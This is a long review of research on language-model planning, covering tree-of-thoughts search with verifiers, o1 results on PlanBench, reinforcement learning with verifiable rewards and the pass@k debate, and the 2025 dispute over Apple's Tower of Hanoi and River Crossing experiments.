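In this scheme, the model also translates plans into the formats that the critics need, helps users fill in missing requirements, and helps experts write the formal description of the actions. Language models may also act as soft critics, but not as hard ones. People help set up new domains and specify new problems, but they stay out of the loop of guesses and corrections because they might steer the model to the answer without noticing.

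With VAL as the critic, GPT-4 reached 82% on Blocksworld within 15 rounds and 70% on the package-delivery problems, but only about 10% on Mystery Blocksworld. Even a sound verifier that blocks every bad plan can't make the model produce a good one. On travel-planning problems, ten rounds of automatic criticism raised success to about six times the baseline, which was 0.7% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Kambhampati and colleagues describe the tree of thoughts as "essentially a way to generate diverse priming prompts" with no deeper connection to search. This understates the method, because the program keeps track of alternatives and returns to them, and the crossword score fell sharply without backtracking. They make a stronger point when they object that people have to design the thoughts and prompts separately for each problem.

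Katz and colleagues raise a similar objection to Kambhampati and colleagues' own proposal, noting that the loop may never arrive at a valid plan. VAL also needs a PDDL description of the domain, which could be given to a classical planner instead. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that where such a planner works, it can be orders of magnitude more efficient, but they answer that many real problems have no complete formal description. Planning a space mission, for instance, may involve several teams and programs that can each find faults in part of a plan, though none could write or verify the whole plan.

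### Whether the program should count

Someone who just wants a puzzle solved hardly needs to know whether the model or the program deserves the credit, and there is also a safety reason to judge the two together. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) count the tree of thoughts among the techniques that can make an existing model more capable. They argue that safety assessments should allow for such additions, because outsiders can build them cheaply after a model's release. A developer who tested only direct answers would have recorded a 7% success rate for GPT-4 on a task where it could reach 74% inside a fairly simple program.

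Davidson and colleagues tried to express each technique's benefit as the amount of extra training that would have produced the same improvement. They had too little data to do this for tree of thoughts, but estimated that it takes about 100 times as much compute to run as a plain answer.

This argument is sound as far as it goes, but a score for the combined system doesn't show that the model can plan. To learn what each part contributes, one has to change the parts separately. Yao and colleagues did this for the Game of 24, using the weaker GPT-3.5 for one or both of the model's jobs:

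| Model that proposes steps | Model that rates positions | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |

The search procedure was the same throughout, so these differences come from the models, mostly from their proposals. A weaker proposer lowers the score by 43 points, compared with only ten for a weaker rater. This is a little surprising, since rating positions seems like the part that requires foresight. GPT-3.5 often failed to suggest useful next steps, and it needed extra examples in its prompt to reach even 19%.

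With GPT-4 in both roles, keeping five candidates per level instead of one raises the score from 45% to 74%. The search accounts for that difference, but it has good alternatives to keep only because GPT-4 proposes them. The 70-point gain over chain-of-thought prompting can't be divided neatly between the model and the program, because each achieves little without the other. The exhaustive search in *Thought of Search* complicates the division further, since it solves every game with no model running.

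### The method as heuristic search

By 2026, search researchers had begun to treat the tree of thoughts as a form of conventional search. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) translates its parts into the field's standard vocabulary. The proposals are a successor function, and the ratings are a heuristic, an estimate of how promising a position is or how far it is from the goal. In this description, the search program fully controls where to look next, while the model proposes next steps and rates positions without keeping a record of the search. Reasoning models also try and abandon alternatives, but within one long trace.

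One weakness of the translation is that the search can keep duplicate positions. In the worked game above, taking 13 − 9 and 10 − 4 in either order leaves the numbers 4 and 6. A classical search program would recognise the duplicate and keep only one copy. A tree of thoughts treats the two as different because the text that led to them is different, so the same position can fill two of the five places. A program could easily compare the remaining numbers in this game, but Sharon considers reliable detection of duplicates an open problem in general, since two passages of prose can describe the same situation in different words.

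The ratings are another weakness. Classical search can guarantee a lowest-cost solution if its heuristic is admissible, meaning it never overestimates the remaining cost. Sharon surveyed a range of systems built on the tree of thoughts and found that they all took their ratings from a language model or another trained network rather than computing them from an explicit model of the problem. Two other systems use A*, the best-known algorithm with such a guarantee, but their estimates of the remaining cost do not preserve it. One possible remedy is to have a language model write the heuristic as a program, which Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp have tried with classical planners.

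*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026), by Pendurkar and Sharon, is about searching with a strict limit on model calls. Their method, Levin tree search, doesn't need separate ratings because it uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its own thoughts. It scores a partial solution of *d* thoughts as *d*/π, where π is the product of the thoughts' probabilities, and always extends the partial solution with the lowest score.

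Suppose the model gives two first steps probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. Their scores, length divided by probability, are about 1.7 and 3.3, so the program extends the first. If the best continuation has a probability of 0.5, that path now has a length of two and a probability of 0.3. Its score rises to 6.7, so the program extends the other first step next. If a solution has a score of *c*, the program extends at most about *c* partial solutions before reaching it. This is because every branch explored by then has a length of at most *c* times its probability, and the probabilities of separate branches add up to no more than one.

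The guarantee is useful only if the model assigns the right steps a reasonable probability. If the correct first move has a very low probability, the bound becomes enormous. The method in effect assumes that the text with high probability under the model is also the text that leads to a solution.

No search order can make up for a lack of variety in the proposals. Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, tested this on creative writing prompts, with eight responses to each. At a medium level of randomness, a tree one level deep produced an average of 2.27 meaningfully different responses, compared with 2.59 from plain chains of thought, and the tree's responses were of lower quality. When the researchers had the program choose a different approach for each branch and write the branch's opening words, the average rose to 4.57.

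## Models trained to reason before answering, from September 2024

Reasoning models learn during training to try alternatives without an outside search program. OpenAI gave few details of how it had trained o1-preview, so the researchers who tested the model in September 2024 could only guess. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a much fuller account of its training methods in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

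### One round of training

The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek first applied it to a base model, one trained only to predict text, and called the result R1-Zero. DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, but did not specify how to reason.

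In each round, the model writes 16 attempts at a question. A program rewards each attempt for a correct final answer and, with equal weight, for using the tags. The training software then compares each attempt's reward *rᵢ* with the rest of its group:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*₁₆)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*₁₆)

Suppose all 16 attempts use the tags and four get the right answer. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update changes the network's parameters so that the four right attempts become more likely and the other twelve less likely. The formula also limits how far one update can shift these probabilities, and penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates of 32 questions each.

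The reward for a right answer does not depend on the steps, so an attempt that reaches the right answer through a false step gets full credit, and a careful attempt that slips in its last line gets none. For planning problems, training could use VAL to check each plan and reward any valid one. DeepSeek deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. It added some constraints for the finished R1, whose training also included thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and a reward for keeping the trace in one language. The language reward slightly lowered the model's accuracy.

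R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its reasoning traces grew longer and included more checking and alternative approaches. Accuracy and trace length jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens.

This kind of training also avoids the problem in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding experiment, because the model can write any steps, including a backward search, and is rewarded if the path is right. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical analysis, attributes the advantage over supervised training mainly to this freedom to explore. It also finds that the basic method has the drawback of making the model's solutions less varied.

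### o1 on PlanBench

Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini within a week of their release. The table compares them with LLaMA 3.1 405B, the best of the ordinary models on plain Blocksworld. None of the prompts included a solved example.

| 600 problems of three to five blocks | LLaMA 3.1 405B | o1-mini | o1-preview | Average time for o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
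| Blocksworld | 62.6% | 56.6% | 97.8% | 40 seconds |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.8% | 19.1% | 52.8% | 83 seconds |
| Blocksworld with random strings | not reported | not reported | 37.3% | 111 seconds |

The change is larger on the disguised problems. The random strings were newly generated, so o1-preview can't have memorised that disguise, but its accuracy still fell by 60 percentage points when the names changed.

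Accuracy also fell sharply with plan length. On 110 undisguised problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans had 20 to 40 actions, o1-preview solved 23.6%, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 actions. A constant error rate per action can't explain this drop. Every plan in the original test had at least two actions, so a score of 97.8% implies an error rate of at most 1.1% per action, and at that rate the model would complete a 40-action plan without error at least 64% of the time. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected a cap on the length of the reasoning trace, because the number of reasoning tokens levelled off on longer problems.

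The researchers also made 100 problems unsolvable by adding an impossible condition to the goal. The model recognised 27 of these, returned an empty plan without explanation for 19, and wrote a full plan for the other 54. On the version with random strings, it recognised only 16 and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. Earlier models had almost never identified an unsolvable problem.

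Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, solved every solvable problem in all three versions, taking about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer. A hundred problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4. The o1-preview price included charges for reasoning tokens that users could not see or limit.

*A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) argues that other methods can match reasoning models for the same money. That is plausible for ordinary Blocksworld. The price of one o1-preview answer would buy about 23 from GPT-4, which had solved 87% of problems within 15 attempts when VAL reported its errors. On Mystery Blocksworld, however, GPT-4 with VAL never got past about 10%, so more attempts were no substitute for o1-preview there.

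### Valid plans and shortest plans

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models*, tested a wider range of problems, with ten in each of six domains. These are the numbers of valid plans:

| Domain | GPT-4 | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Tyreworld (changing the wheels of a vehicle) | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Grippers (robots carry balls between rooms) | 7 | 8 | 9 |
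| Floortile (robots paint a grid of tiles) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Barman (a robot mixes drinks) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Termes (a robot builds towers of blocks) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers counted how many plans were optimal, meaning as short as possible, in two of the domains. Nine of o1-preview's ten Blocksworld plans were optimal, and so were seven of its nine Grippers plans. GPT-4 found an optimal plan for two Grippers problems. The one Grippers problem that o1-preview failed needed no actions, because the balls were already in the right room. The model misread the goal and moved them. When random symbols replaced the names in Tyreworld, o1-preview's score fell from ten to two.

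In Floortile, robots cannot cross tiles that they have already painted, so they can trap themselves. GPT-4 broke a rule in nine of its ten attempts, and o1-preview in three. In the other seven, o1-preview followed the rules but failed to reach the goal. This suggests that o1-preview improved on GPT-4 more at taking legal actions than at choosing among them, though ten problems is a very small sample. In Barman and Termes, however, all of o1-preview's failures involved broken rules.

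### Pass@k and the case against new ability

Reinforcement learning can only reward attempts that the model actually makes. A sceptic can therefore argue that it creates no new ability and merely makes existing ability easier to sample. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled attempts is correct. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, then *k* independent attempts include a success with probability

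1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If a model has a 2% chance on each of two problems, and training raises one to 90% but lowers the other to zero, its average chance of success on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 2% to 45%, while its average chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from 99% to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but it can solve only one of the two problems.

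Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. The trained models were ahead at *k* = 1, but the base models overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test set, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than the trained version at *k* = 128. Tests on programming and on problems with images gave similar results.

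The researchers concluded that the trained models' reasoning did not go beyond what the base models could already do. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's successful attempts at 25 GSM8K questions that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them. A program is also very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions too, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers checked only two problems.

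Distillation, which trains a model on traces from a stronger one, had a different effect. A Qwen model trained on R1's traces beat its base model at every *k*.

None of these tests involved planning. Pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right, and VAL can do that for plans. If the pattern does hold for planning, a base model with enough attempts and a checker might therefore solve as many problems as a trained one, though it would use more compute per problem.

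### The replies, and the evidence of 2026

One reply is that pass@k counts correct answers reached through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and finds an advantage for trained models at every *k*. This may explain part of the mathematics results, but it fits the programming results poorly.

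Experiments with artificial tasks give better evidence of new ability, because the researchers control what the model has already learned. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model individual functions that transform strings of text. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one function to the output of another, in combinations it had not seen, and this skill carried over to longer combinations. Next-token training on the same data did not have this effect. The model had to learn the individual functions first, and *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

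Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small transformer from scratch to rewrite strings with fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They could check every step it wrote. The model then had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts.

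On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of 32 problems even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning on only easier levels, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several rules into one valid step, for instance by turning "bae" directly into "a". The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, but invalid shortcuts were more common in failed attempts than in successful ones, so training suppressed them. A comparison model trained to imitate its own successful attempts also copied their invalid steps, and improved less. The main result also held for Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on simplifying logic circuits.

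Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation for the falling curves that Yue and colleagues found. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 on that problem is already almost 100%. More training on the problem can't raise that figure much, but it makes the model's solutions less varied. Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics for 20 passes through the data. Between passes 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

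Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during the same training, but a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable. Some of this movement is due to chance, since a problem with a 0.2% success rate has a 60% chance of being failed 256 times in a row. A further experiment gives stronger evidence that training can make new problems solvable. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems that it had just failed eight times out of eight, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Their improved method also concentrates on such problems, but its gains in pass@256 were at most 0.4 points on three of four test sets. On the fourth, AIME 2025, it gained ten points, or three problems out of 30.

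A model trained with DeepSeek's formula would learn nothing from those problems, because if all 16 attempts fail, they all get the same reward and none differs from the group average. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as the reason standard training has trouble extending the range of problems a model can solve. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving wrong answers a negative reward even when the whole group was wrong.

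*Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that after standard training, a model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve, and newly solved 5.4%. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) report that training raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 58.0% to 61.3% on the first attempt, and from 94.5% to 96.9% within 256 attempts. They take this as support for the view that training only sharpens existing ability, because the base model could already solve nearly all the problems. But the rise at 256 attempts is the opposite of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found.

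The distinction between sharpening and new ability becomes less useful for long plans. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that errors compound over a long chain of reasoning, so better execution of familiar steps can let a model solve problems it previously could not. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time has about a 0.6% chance of completing a 30-step task at least once in 256 attempts. If its accuracy rises to 95% per step, it succeeds on 21% of single attempts without having learned any new kind of step.

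This would not help a model that doesn't know which steps to take. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments by Qin and colleagues (2025) that separated planning from execution in mathematical problem solving. In these experiments, reinforcement learning mostly made execution more reliable on problems the model already knew how to solve, while weak planning limited its performance on unfamiliar ones.

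### What the comparisons leave open about written steps

The pass@k experiments compare a model before and after training, and the model writes out steps in both conditions. They measure the effect of training, so they provide little evidence about whether prompting an unchanged model for a chain of thought helps it plan. Similarly, o1-preview's success doesn't refute the finding of Stechly and colleagues that a few worked examples failed to teach GPT-4 a reliable procedure, because training changes a network's parameters and prompting does not.

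The difference between LLaMA's 62.6% and o1-preview's 97.8% also does not measure the effect of the written steps. The two systems came from different companies and differed in their networks, their training data and the amount of text they wrote before answering. OpenAI may also have trained o1-preview on planning problems. A fairer comparison uses one model with its reasoning switched on and off, as in the experiments that found gains of 2.1 to 12.7 points. That comparison is still imperfect, because a model trained to reason at length may answer unusually badly when it can't.

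## The Tower of Hanoi dispute of 2025: failed reasoning or a flawed test

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a comparison of reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts, using puzzles that could be enlarged one piece at a time. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but that both kinds of model scored zero beyond a certain size. Some readers took this as proof that the models do not reason. Others soon replied that the larger puzzles needed longer answers than the models could write, and that some had no solution. Apple later revised the study and dropped some of the disputed puzzles.

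### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The best known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks of different sizes sits on the left of three pegs, and the goal is to move the whole stack to the right peg. Each move takes the top disk from one peg and puts it on another, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. Apple's instructions to the models included this solution for three disks, with disk 1 the smallest:

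| Step | Move | Left peg (bottom to top) | Middle peg | Right peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty |
| 1 | Disk 1 to the right | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
| 2 | Disk 2 to the middle | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Disk 1 to the middle | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
| 4 | Disk 3 to the right | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | Disk 1 to the left | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | Disk 2 to the right | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
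| 7 | Disk 1 to the right | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

The largest disk can move only when all the others are on the spare peg, and the others must then move back on top of it. If *M*(*N*) is the smallest number of moves for *N* disks, then *M*(*N*) = 2*M*(*N* − 1) + 1, which gives *M*(*N*) = 2^*N* − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution.

The moves are easy to choose, however, so the puzzle is almost entirely a test of execution. Disk 1 moves every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on the turns in between, only one legal move doesn't involve disk 1.

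In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides on a row with one empty cell, by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The fourth puzzle is a version of Blocksworld with room for only three stacks, which makes it harder than the usual version because the solver can't simply put every block on the table first.

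Apple tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and compared DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator replayed the moves and accepted any valid solution, not only the shortest.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better, and on the largest, every model failed. This pattern held when Apple gave both kinds of model the same number of tokens, which let the ordinary models make more attempts, but on MATH-500 the ordinary models caught up under equal budgets. The results on medium puzzles are good evidence that long written reasoning helps with this kind of problem. Comparing Claude with and without long reasoning is a better test than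 comparing o1-preview with LLaMA, because the model is the same in both conditions. Most of the attention, however, went to the failures on the largest puzzles.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that Claude solved fewer than 80% of the seven-disk puzzles and almost none with eight disks. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but less as they neared the size at which they failed, although they had plenty of tokens left. The drop in length was steepest in OpenAI's o3-mini and mildest in Claude.

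Apple examined the reasoning traces to see when correct solutions appeared. With one to three disks, Claude often found the solution early and then tried wrong ones. In one published trace, a model solved the two-disk puzzle in three moves and then went over the same solution six more times, partly because it interpreted the goal as containing a typo. With four to seven disks, solutions became somewhat more accurate later in the trace. With eight or more disks, hardly any were correct at any point.

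In another experiment, Apple put the recursive algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, and the models failed at about the same number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, since following a procedure should take less work than discovering one. But the algorithm is in many textbooks and the models could almost certainly have produced it unaided, so the prompt gave them little new information. The result suggests that their difficulty was in execution, as it was for GPT-4 when Stechly and colleagues asked it to build tall stacks of blocks.

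### Whether the answers were too long to write

The most quoted reply was Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of it, and Lawsen supplied the main idea and ran the experiments. One objection was that a model can't give a correct answer if the answer doesn't fit within its output limit. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the full list of moves takes this much space:

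| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one complete list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A 64,000-token limit has room for the complete list of moves for 12 disks but not for 13. Apple's instructions also told the models to write out the complete list for any solution they considered while reasoning. A model that did so once and then repeated the list as its answer would run out of space at 12 disks, though not at 11.

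The objection is therefore correct for the largest puzzles. No model could have listed the moves for 15 disks within the limit, so a score of zero there doesn't measure its reasoning. But the limit can't explain failure at eight disks, where 64,000 tokens would hold the complete list 25 times.

Lawsen's first version had a better explanation for the failures at eight disks. Lawsen assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves after each new one, so the number of tokens would grow with the square of the number of moves, putting the limit at six or seven disks. Readers pointed out that models don't write their solutions this way, and Lawsen changed the argument. The corrected version suggests that models stop before they run out of tokens, and quotes one model's output: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

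If models failed mainly because they cut their answers short, the moves they did list should be correct. Apple's revised version reports that with eight disks, the first error typically came at around move 40 of 255, although an appendix puts it at about 50. Move 40 is only 400 tokens into the list, by Lawsen's estimate. Some models may well have cut long answers short, but that would not make their earlier moves illegal.

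Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each new request started from the position the previous moves had produced, so no single answer had to be long. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks.

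They also tried having two copies of the model take turns and share a record of the moves. This worked worse, and failures began at four disks. The two copies rarely broke a rule, but in most trials they ended up moving disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

Occasional slips could still add up when a model is asked for only a few moves at a time, because it must get all 255 moves right. But a constant rate of slips fits Apple's results poorly. If Claude completed 80% of the seven-disk puzzles, which take 127 moves, the same error rate per move would let it complete about 64% of those with eight disks, but it completed almost none. Something about the larger puzzle must also have made individual moves less reliable or changed the model's approach. Apple's data support this, since models sometimes got past move 100 with eight disks but went wrong before move 50 with 15.

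Random sampling could also have caused some errors. Apple had drawn each token at random from the model's probabilities (temperature 1). The revised paper adds a test in which R1 always chose the most likely token (temperature zero), and Apple kept its conclusion. This setting removes the randomness, but the most likely token can still be wrong. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) treats such mistakes statistically, and *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a far longer Hanoi solution.

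### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is much stronger. Apple used a three-seat boat for puzzles with more than three pairs, including some with six or more, which have no solution with that boat. Lawsen and the replication team both cite earlier mathematical work for this, but a short argument also shows it.

After every trip, everyone is on one bank or the other. If there are agents on both banks, every actor shares a bank with an agent, so every actor's own agent must be there too. Each bank then holds only complete pairs. Otherwise, all the agents are on the same bank.

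The boat has three seats, so at least six pairs of agents can't all cross in one trip. At some point, then, there must be complete pairs on both banks. The trip that first leads to this carries at most three agents, so when it ends, the boat and at most three pairs are on the far bank.

Someone has to bring the boat back. If all the agents on the far bank return, every agent is back on the starting side. Otherwise, the boat must carry exactly one complete pair, because splitting a pair would break the rule and two pairs don't fit. That leaves at most two pairs on the far bank. The next trip can bring one pair over again, but the trip after that has to take one back, so the total never grows.

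To finish, all the agents still on the near bank must cross together. With six or more pairs, at most two pairs are already across, so at least four agents remain, which is too many for a boat that holds three people. With five pairs, only three agents remain, and they fit.

Apple scored every attempt at these impossible puzzles as a failure. Lawsen also describes the models as correctly recognising that the puzzles had no solution, but offers no evidence. This can't safely be assumed, because o1-preview recognised only 27 of 100 unsolvable Blocksworld problems in 2024. Apple's revised version omits river crossings with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but does not plainly say that those crossings were unsolvable.

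Claude also failed on solvable River Crossing puzzles. With three pairs and a two-seat boat, a solution takes 11 moves, and Claude typically made an illegal move after about four. Yet it was almost perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models saw few River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs during training because the web contains few examples. That would fit the results, but the next move in Hanoi is also easier to find because the solution follows a regular pattern.

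One published trace shows a model failing with two pairs. It sends the first pair across and brings the agent back, then wrongly decides that this breaks the rule. Later it makes the same two moves without objection. It then sends the second pair over, which leaves the first actor with the second agent and without their own. The model overlooks this violation and declares the puzzle solved. The instructions had included a valid solution for two pairs as an example of the answer format. Neither output length nor an impossible puzzle can explain the mistake.

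Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable crossings, with ten attempts at each. It had little trouble with two and three pairs in a two-seat boat, and also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs in a four-seat boat. The model wrote the most and succeeded least often with five pairs in a three-seat boat.

The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because the model hardly needs to plan and only has to repeat a simple pattern accurately. With four seats, the boat can take two pairs over and bring one back without ever splitting a pair, and repeating this gets all 100 pairs across in 197 trips. With five pairs and three seats, the model has to find one of the few routes that work.

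Removing the impossible puzzles makes the test fair, but the comparison with Apple's results is still uneven. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a stronger model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may partly explain its better scores on the remaining puzzles. The replication also contradicts itself, giving the correct limit of five pairs for a three-seat boat but discussing larger groups in the same boat as if they had more solutions and were easier to solve.

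Still, the 100-pair result shows that these models could write out a long list of moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro could write nearly 200 correct crossings in one answer but could not complete the 255 moves for eight disks, even a few at a time. The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen also argues. Apple's figures support this, since models scored above 50% on Hanoi puzzles of about 100 moves but consistently failed river-crossing puzzles of about ten.

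Lawsen also objects that Apple asked for the shortest solution in Blocksworld but graded only whether the solution was valid. The models may have worked on a harder problem than Apple meant to test, because finding a shortest plan is NP-hard. Apple's original prompt for Checker Jumping also asked for a minimum solution, but this made no difference because all solutions have the same length. With *n* checkers of each color, every red checker has to pass every blue one by a single jump, which takes *n*² jumps, and the remaining distance always takes 2*n* slides. Apple removed the word "minimum" from both prompts in the revised version. The complaint is reasonable for Blocksworld, but Lawsen did not test whether the wording affected the scores.

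### Writing a program instead of the moves

In one small experiment, Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 for a Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. All four did this with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that there were too few trials for good statistics.

The result is easy to believe, because programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi are common on the web. It shows that the models could state the algorithm, perhaps from memory, but not that they could follow it for hundreds of steps, an ability Apple found lacking even when the prompt included the algorithm. Lawsen's description of the programs as evidence of "intact reasoning capabilities" therefore overstates the result. Lawsen's test and Apple's are compatible, and together they suggest that the models could state the procedure but could not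 carry it out reliably.

The comment's origins have also damaged its reputation. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Lawsen later called it a joke full of errors and was alarmed by how widely it spread. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen as having intended "obvious satire". Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, cited the admission against people who had treated the comment as a refutation. Even the corrected version lists Apple's paper under the reference number of DeepSeek's report on R1. But the arguments have to be judged separately, and the one about impossible river crossings is correct regardless of who wrote it or why.

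Lawrence Chan, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, defended the models more carefully. In *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, Chan placed Apple's study in a long line of work on the limits of language models, and noted that larger models had since overcome many of the weaknesses in that work. The Decoder reports that Chan also argued that writing less on very large puzzles could be good judgement, since a model that recognises it would make mistakes over thousands of moves may do better to describe the method or offer a program.

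That account is plausible for 15 disks but less convincing for eight, where the full answer would take only a few thousand tokens. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also found that the model used fewer tokens per request once the puzzle became too hard, even though each request was for only a few moves. The model can't simply have been avoiding a long list, though it could still have been responding to the size of the whole puzzle.

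Chan also argues that there is little reason to judge language models alone, because people use them with tools such as code interpreters. Apple argues against allowing tools in this test. It used the puzzles to study how the models reason, and Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's two lead authors, told Marcus that the point was "not just about 'solving' the puzzle". As with the tree of thoughts, a test of the model's own ability has to exclude help from other programs.

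Excluding tools limits what Apple's test can show, since a model that can't track eight disks in text may still do excellent work when it can run code. The results support the claim that models from early 2025 struggled to carry out solutions in text, but not the broader claim that they lack generalisable reasoning, partly because the Tower of Hanoi requires so little choice and partly because Claude's thinking mode helped on medium puzzles.

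### The same puzzles with newer models

Later researchers have reused Apple's puzzles, sometimes for purposes other than testing leading models. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) expands the four puzzles into 10,817 problems with shortest solutions to train small networks that predict one state at a time.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six reasoning models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's four. The models included GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All six solved the Tower of Hanoi at the two lowest difficulty levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved it at the fourth. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level, although it had the best overall record, solving about 80% of all the puzzles.

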